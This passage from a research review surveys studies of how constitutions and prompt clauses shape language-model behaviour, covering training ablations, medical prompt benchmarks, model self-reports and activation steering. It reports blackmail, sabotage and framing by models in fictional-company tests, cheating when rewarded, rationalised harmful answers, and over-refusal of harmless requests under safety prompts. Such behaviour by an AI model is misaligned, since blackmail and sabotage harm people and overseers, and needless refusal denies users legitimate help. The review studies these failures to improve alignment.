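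Demonstrations could also override the documents. In another experiment, the charter's choice of crew was the cheapest in all 8,192 demonstrations. When the two later differed, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with ones that favored the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. The rate fell to 13%, although the model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

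The documents about self-preservation held up somewhat better. When 2% of the demonstrations on Qwen2.5 opposed the constitution, harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model without the documents.

Most of these results come from one training run per condition, and AI companies may have better methods than the public ones the researchers copied. Still, the reversal was large enough that a developer should probably check training examples for conflicts with a clause before concluding that the clause is badly written.

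### Which ingredient reduced Claude's blackmail

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its training after the Claude 4 models blackmailed people in the fictional-company tests. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the constitution doesn't directly mention such scenarios and the stories weren't about blackmail.

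Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and related misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories showed an AI with good "mental health", for example one that set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues think this theme was important, but say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

Another problem with the comparison is that the stories added about 30 million tokens of training text, and the researchers had found that more text of this kind generally helps. A control that instead added 30 million tokens of ordinary constitutional documents would show whether stories help more than the same amount of ordinary text.

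A different experiment came closer to testing the constitution's contribution. The researchers generated conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude wrote a first answer, then reread the conversation with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it. Training on just 3 million tokens of these conversations cut the average rate of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime to about 1%. Without the rewrite, the rate was 19%.

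The rewrite was therefore essential, but during it Claude both wrote a second draft and read the constitution. To separate the effects of the two, the researchers would need to have Claude improve its answers without the constitution, or with an unrelated section of it. The second control would be especially useful because it would begin to show whether the content of a particular section matters.

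They found a similar effect with ordinary system prompts. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a temptation much like those in the tests lowered misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new examples with different instructions added to the system prompt, and deleted the instructions before training. The most effective instruction was to be transparent, be honest about uncertainty and respect established rules. Training on the examples generated with it lowered misbehavior to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, but it explained its ethical reasons more often in those generated with the instruction.

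This supports Anthropic's view that models learn more from reasons than from correct actions alone. It also means a clause can influence a model that is never shown it, by changing the answers the model is later trained on.

The gains from constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behavior. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

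### The same rules for different reasons

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, November 2026) tested that situation with three constitutions for gpt-oss-20b. All three contained the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America, and prefer six listed cheeses. One gave no reasons for the rules. Another said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from loyalty to America. For example, it said that avoiding harm would help the world trust American AI.

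The models were trained on documents, then on example answers, and finally with rewards from a model judge that checked answers against the constitution. They learned the reasons as well as the rules. When asked to explain a choice, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the one with American reasons talked about benefits to America.

The researchers then rewrote harmful requests as math problems and rewarded the models for answering them fully, which broke the rule against harm. After 60 training steps, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind, up from 8%. The models with constitutions reached 55% to 64% by then, but by 120 steps they were at 85% to 91%, close to the original model's 92%.

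The reason behind the rules made little difference to any of this. It also mattered little when the researchers rewarded cheating on programming tasks, though there they compared only the assigned rules and the American reasons. No constitution did consistently better on later tests of honesty, harmful behavior or ability.

As a control, the researchers deleted only the "Avoid Harm" rule from the constitution that gave no reasons, removed the matching criteria from the judges, and repeated all three stages of training. After 60 steps of the opposing rewards, this model gave harmful answers to 59% of the requests rewritten as math, about the same as the models that had the rule.

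Before those rewards began, models with and without the rule both gave harmful answers less than 1% of the time. So the constitution training made gpt-oss-20b more resistant, but the rule against harm apparently wasn't the cause. The other four rules or the example answers could have contributed, since the examples came from a model that already refused plainly worded harmful requests. Someone who had compared only the full constitution with no constitution would naturally have credited the rule.

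This is the nearest equivalent to deleting a line from a prompt, and the rule had almost no measurable effect. But the experiment tested one rule on one small model, and gpt-oss-20b had learned to refuse harmful requests long before it was trained on this constitution. Deleting a rule such as the preference for particular cheeses, which opposes the model's default behavior, might matter much more.

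### Why the two studies of reasons disagree

Li and colleagues found that reasons sharply reduced policy misuse, but Khursheed and colleagues found no such protection. After 120 steps, 92% of the harmful answers from the models with constitutions came after an argument that the model's rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One such argument was that a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The model with the American reasons produced these arguments about as often as the others.

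The most likely explanation is the difference in what training rewarded. Li and colleagues tested models after training that consistently favored good behavior, so a model that had learned the purpose of a rule would not have earned more reward by reinterpreting it. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers, so a model that retained its rules could earn the reward by finding a way around them.

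The quality of the reasons may also matter. Protecting America's lead in AI is a roundabout reason not to help someone commit a crime, and it could be easier to argue away than concern for the victim. The study didn't test a constitution with more direct reasons.

Results from before the opposing rewards weakly suggested the benefit that Li and colleagues found. In the fictional-company tests, the model with American reasons took harmful actions in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.5% for the one without reasons and 9.6% for the one with assigned rules. The original model's rate was 2.4%. But each constitution went through this training only once, so chance variation in training could explain a difference of a few points.

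The three texts differed in more than the reasons they gave. The version with assigned rules listed specific requirements under each rule, such as correcting errors without waiting for someone to notice them, while the version without reasons had no such lists. This makes small differences between the models even harder to interpret.

### Constitutions in the prompt

Many organizations can't afford to retrain the model they run, so they can use a constitution only in the prompt. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared three medical constitutions with a plain prompt on ten open-weight models. The constitutions were the American Medical Association's (AMA) principles of medical ethics, the World Health Organization's (WHO) guidance on AI for health, and a simple safety prompt based on "first, do no harm".

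The models answered 400 clinical dilemmas and 400 more general questions about medical ethics. The other nine models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on respect for the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm, beneficence (actively helping the patient) and justice. On a sample of 100 answers, the panel's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with those of human annotators. These are the averages for the clinical dilemmas:

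| Constitution | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Beneficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.64 | 1.77 | 1.89 | 1.36 |
| AMA | 1.73 | 1.79 | 1.93 | 1.42 |
| WHO | 1.73 | 1.77 | 1.87 | 1.53 |
| "First, do no harm" | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.88 | 1.33 |

Autonomy and justice scores rose the most in absolute terms. Beneficence barely changed, but it started at 1.89 out of 2 and had little room to rise. The AMA text closed more than a third of the gap to the maximum score for beneficence, compared with about a quarter for autonomy and a tenth for justice.

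The score changes roughly match what each text emphasizes. The WHO guidance stresses autonomy and fair access to care, and it raised the scores for autonomy and justice. The safety prompt lowered both and slightly raised the score for avoiding harm. But Yang and colleagues compared whole documents, so their results don't show which lines were responsible. Deleting the passages on fair access, or reversing a single priority, would test this more directly.

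The scoring may also exaggerate how much the advice changed. An answer could earn points for justice by discussing fair distribution of resources or mentioning the needs of vulnerable groups. A model whose prompt mentions fair access may add a paragraph on the subject and still recommend the same treatment. Recording which option each answer recommends would distinguish changes in the recommendation from added discussion.

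The WHO text gave most models their highest overall score on the dilemmas, but it lowered the score of Llama 3 8B, an old and small model, from 1.57 to 1.25. That model scored lower on all four principles, including autonomy and justice. A change in priorities should have raised at least one of these scores, so the long governance text may instead have made the answers worse. The same text slightly raised the model's score on the general ethics questions.

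A short test can catch most such failures. Yang and colleagues chose a constitution for each model using only 30 of the 400 dilemmas. Their choice matched the one from the full set about 90% of the time, and no model lost more than 0.02 points overall.

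## Can the model or its internal activity show which clause is acting?

A model asked which instruction caused its answer can produce a convincing explanation just by reading the prompt and guessing which instruction should have mattered. Asking takes only one message, though, while testing every line of a long prompt can take hundreds of thousands of runs.

We can check a model's explanation of which clause is acting by removing clauses one at a time. If the model names the right clause, removing it should change the output more than removing any other.

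### Asking the model

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) scores models on how well they predict the effect of removing part of a prompt. In its component-attribution test, a language model divides a prompt into three parts. The researchers remove one part at a time, as in leave-one-out testing, and record the flip rate, or how often the answer differs from the answer to the full prompt. Separately, they show the tested model the full prompt and ask which part's removal would change its answer the most.

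In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 had to work out how many hours two people would need to finish a 360-piece puzzle if together they placed six pieces a minute. The prompt also told it to give a smaller number than the calculation gave. It instead gave the correct answer, 1, in all five runs.

| Part removed | Five answers | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle size and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.20 |
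| Request for the answer in hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 1.00 |
| Instruction to give a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.00 |

When asked, Claude named the instruction to give a smaller number, the only part whose removal changed nothing. It reasoned that the instruction would push its answer below 1, to perhaps 0.5. But without the request for hours, one of the five answers was 30 instead of 60, so Claude may have followed the instruction once.

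Claude made a similar mistake about added text. It predicted that its willingness to answer a question about bodybuilding supplements would depend more on a warning to "refuse immediately" if a request could be misused than on a demand for JSON. The warning caused no refusals in five runs, while the demand for JSON caused one. One refusal is weak evidence that the prediction was wrong, and a self-report can't be graded more reliably than the experiment used to check it.

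Six frontier models averaged 81% on the component-attribution test. That sounds better than it is, because Zeng and colleagues accept any of the tied parts when several have the highest flip rate. By default, they draw only one answer per version of the prompt, so every flip rate is 0 or 1 and ties are common. Suppose each removal changes the answer with probability q, independently of the others. A model that picks a part at random is then correct with probability:

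**q + (1 − q)³**

The first term covers picking a part whose removal changes the answer. The second covers prompts where no removal changes it, so every choice counts as correct. The total is at least 61% for any value of q.

### What training improves

To correct for this, the researchers also report skill, which is the model's score minus the score for always naming whichever part is most often correct. They used reinforcement learning to train three open models on questions about how changes to a prompt had affected their own answers. The table shows skill on component attribution, in percentage points, for versions trained on that task:

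| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.6 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | +3.0 | +7.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +3.2 | +13.7 |

The training questions came from about 100 datasets and the test questions from four others, so the gains extend to new datasets. They also extend to some other questions about the model's behavior, such as which of three added instructions is most likely to change its answer. But the same training made Llama and GPT-OSS slightly worse at predicting how often they would answer correctly. Training on component attribution alone raised average skill across nine kinds of question from −0.7 to +6.1 points on Llama and from +8.0 to +13.2 on GPT-OSS, but only from +10.8 to +11.9 on Qwen.

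Some of the improvement came from fewer formatting errors rather than better self-knowledge, because the scoring treats an answer in the wrong format as a failure. When the researchers trained on all the tasks together, more accurate self-reports accounted for 88% of the gain in raw score on Qwen, but only 45% on Llama and 38% on GPT-OSS. The test prompts were also short, so the results may not extend to a system prompt with dozens of clauses.

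A model can report correctly on itself without special access to its own workings. After training to predict flip rates, Qwen predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did. But Qwen and GPT-OSS each predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. An editor who only wants a good guess could therefore ask a stronger model about a weaker one.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether self-reports help to repair a prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 revised a deliberately ambiguous grading rubric over five rounds, using either the grading model's results or its self-reports of how it made decisions. For every untrained model, self-reports led to worse rubrics than results did. For the best trained version of each open model, self-reports led to better rubrics, but the researchers chose the version with the largest advantage, which exaggerates the benefit. In their detailed example, using an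 untrained model's results still gave the lowest error (0.43, compared with 0.61 using a trained model's self-reports).

Self-reports seem more useful for deciding which clauses to test first than for deciding which to delete.

### How safety prompts move a request

Researchers can also compare a model's internal activity with and without a clause. As the model processes a prompt, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Adding or removing a clause changes these numbers.

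*On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, examined whether safety prompts help a model recognize harm or only make it refuse more. The researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate requests and kept 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones. The two sets were similar in length and shared verbs, such as "construct" in how to construct a false story and how to construct a bridge. The researchers tested eight models with 7 billion parameters on these requests, with three different safety prompts and with none.

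They took the activations of the last token before the answer and reduced them to two dimensions. The harmful and harmless requests already formed largely separate groups without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably separate them further. The safety prompts moved both groups in similar directions, which usually pointed partly toward the region where the models refused more often.

The models' answers are consistent with this. On Orca 2, one safety prompt cut compliance with harmful requests from 54% to 2% and raised refusals of harmless ones from 0% to 4%. Llama 2 Chat already refused all the harmful requests, so the same prompt only raised its refusals of harmless ones, from 4% to 21%. These results are also consistent with the later finding that system prompts mostly change a model's caution, although both models are now very old.

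Zheng and colleagues then replaced the words of a safety prompt with trainable numbers, which they adjusted to move harmful requests further toward refusal and harmless ones away from it. For the Llama 2 safety prompt, this lowered average compliance on a separate set of harmful requests from 10.3% to 1.4%. The result suggests that the direction affects behavior, but the trained numbers could also have changed the model's behavior in other ways.

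### Reading a reversed priority

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, examined a single clause inside a constitution placed in the prompt. The full constitution had 26 clauses covering ten values, and a shorter version had 11 clauses. They reversed one priority clause, for example by putting helpfulness above avoiding harm, and kept the other clauses and the user's request the same. The requests put the two values in conflict, as when someone asks how to knock down a wasp nest without professional help.

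A model judge scored how well each answer preserved each value, from 0 to 100, and the difference showed which value had won. The researchers then fitted a readout, a weighted sum of activations that predicts this outcome. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen answer that violates the priority above one that respects it. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results for the 11-clause constitution, using only information available before the answer begins:

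| Basis of the prediction | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the end of the prompt | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words of the request and the stated priority | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| The stated priority alone | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

A similar readout on the 7B model reached 0.87 with the full constitution. The activations therefore contain information about which value will win that is missing from both the clause's direction and a simple analysis of the words.

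The readout predicts whether the answer will respect the priority, so it can work even when the model ignores the clause. It is therefore not a detector for the clause. Readouts trained on prompts with explicit priorities also worked on requests without any, with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.79, compared with 0.47 to 0.54 for the text classifier. To measure the clause's effect, we would still have to compare the answers under the two versions of the clause.

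### Why a trace isn't a cause

A model's activations depend on the whole prompt, so they can contain information about a clause that has little or no effect on the output. For example, a classifier could probably tell from the activations whether a prompt contains "answer in English", even if users already write in English and the clause changes only one reply in a hundred.

Attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones, have a similar problem. In simplified form, one attention unit computes:

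**output = Σ aᵢvᵢ**

Here aᵢ is the weight on token i, and vᵢ is the information the unit takes from it. A clause can receive a large weight but contribute little because its vᵢ values are small or later layers don't use that information. It can also receive almost no weight while the model writes its answer and still matter, because earlier layers have already copied its content into other tokens.

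An intervention by Che and Wu provides better evidence. They steered Qwen2.5-7B by fixing the strength of one direction in its activations at every token. On requests with no stated priority, switching between opposite settings moved the judged difference between the two values by an average of 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 3.2 points for random directions. Steering made the answers slightly less coherent, scoring 85 out of 100 compared with 88 for random directions.

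The direction can therefore change behavior, but it isn't specific to one clause. When the researchers steered one conflict with a direction fitted to another, the outcome still shifted as intended by more than 10 points in 86% of comparisons. The direction may represent a broad contrast between doing what the user wants and protecting someone, which many clauses could affect.

The steering experiment also doesn't show that the written clause works through this direction. Che and Wu acknowledge that identifying the model's own mechanism needs further causal tests. One such test, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another. Suppose reversing a clause raises the share of replies that protect privacy from 20% to 80%. An experimenter could make two swaps:

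- Keep the original clause, but set the direction to the strength it has on the same request with the reversed clause. If the share rises to 70%, the change in this direction is enough to produce most of the effect.
- Use the reversed clause, but hold the direction at its original strength. If the share falls to 30%, most of the effect depends on this direction.

If neither swap changes the share, the direction can be used to detect the clause but does not produce the clause's effect. If only the first swap changes the share, the model may have a second mechanism that produces the same behavior, much as a prompt can have two brevity clauses. Swapping random directions by the same amount would show whether any change of that size has a similar effect.

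### Reproducing an instruction that is gone

If a change in activations is enough to produce an instruction's effect, it should be possible to delete the instruction and keep the behavior. Li, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Harness*, trained small changes of this kind. They first had a model answer questions with an instruction in the prompt, such as to break a problem into numbered steps. They then removed the instruction and trained a shift in activations that made the same model reproduce those answers. On tasks with written answers, they trained only on the correct ones. The shift after each layer has the form:

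**x′ = x + sα U φ(Dx)**

Here x is a token's activations, D reduces them to eight numbers, φ is a simple function, and U expands the result back to full size. Training adjusts only D and U. The rest of the model and the scale α stay fixed, and s controls the strength when the model runs.

The researchers first tested whether the written instructions helped. Of 49 combinations of instruction, model and dataset, only 10 showed a statistically significant gain. In 8 of those 10, the shift recovered at least half of the gain.

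Sometimes the shift did much better than the instruction. On a set of programming problems, Qwen3-4B solved about 4% with no instruction, 40% to 47% with one of three written instructions, and 66% to 69% with the corresponding shifts. Li and colleagues think the written instructions made the model use too much of its 512-token limit on the required structure. But with the shift for numbered steps, the model wrote about as many steps (4.6 on average) as with the instruction (4.5), so saved space probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Training only on correct answers may also have taught the model to present its code in a form the grader could read, which it rarely did by default.

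Accuracy alone therefore can't show that a shift has captured an instruction. Two other results are better evidence. A shift of the same size, trained on the correct answers without the instruction's influence, also raised accuracy but didn't produce behaviors such as numbered steps. An instruction to verify answers lowered Llama 3.2 1B's score on math problems by 10.7 points, and the corresponding shift lowered it by 6.7 points and produced as much checking as the instruction did. General training on the task would be unlikely to reproduce this harmful effect.

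The shift and the text are still not equivalent. An instruction to consult the tests before writing code lowered accuracy on science questions by 19.3 points, but a shift trained from that instruction on another task raised it by 6.7. On the programming problems, an instruction to use numbered steps gained about 37 points and one to write out expressions first gained about 43, but the two together gained only 8.8, an interaction of about −71 points. Adding the two shifts gained 62.4 points. The instructions may therefore conflict because the model is trying to satisfy two written formats at once.

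A successful shift shows that a change in activations can produce the behavior without the model reading the instruction. It doesn't show that the written instruction causes the same change, because the shift is trained only to produce similar answers. Failure would be just as hard to interpret, because the instruction might work in a way that eight numbers per layer can't capture, or training might not have found a suitable shift.
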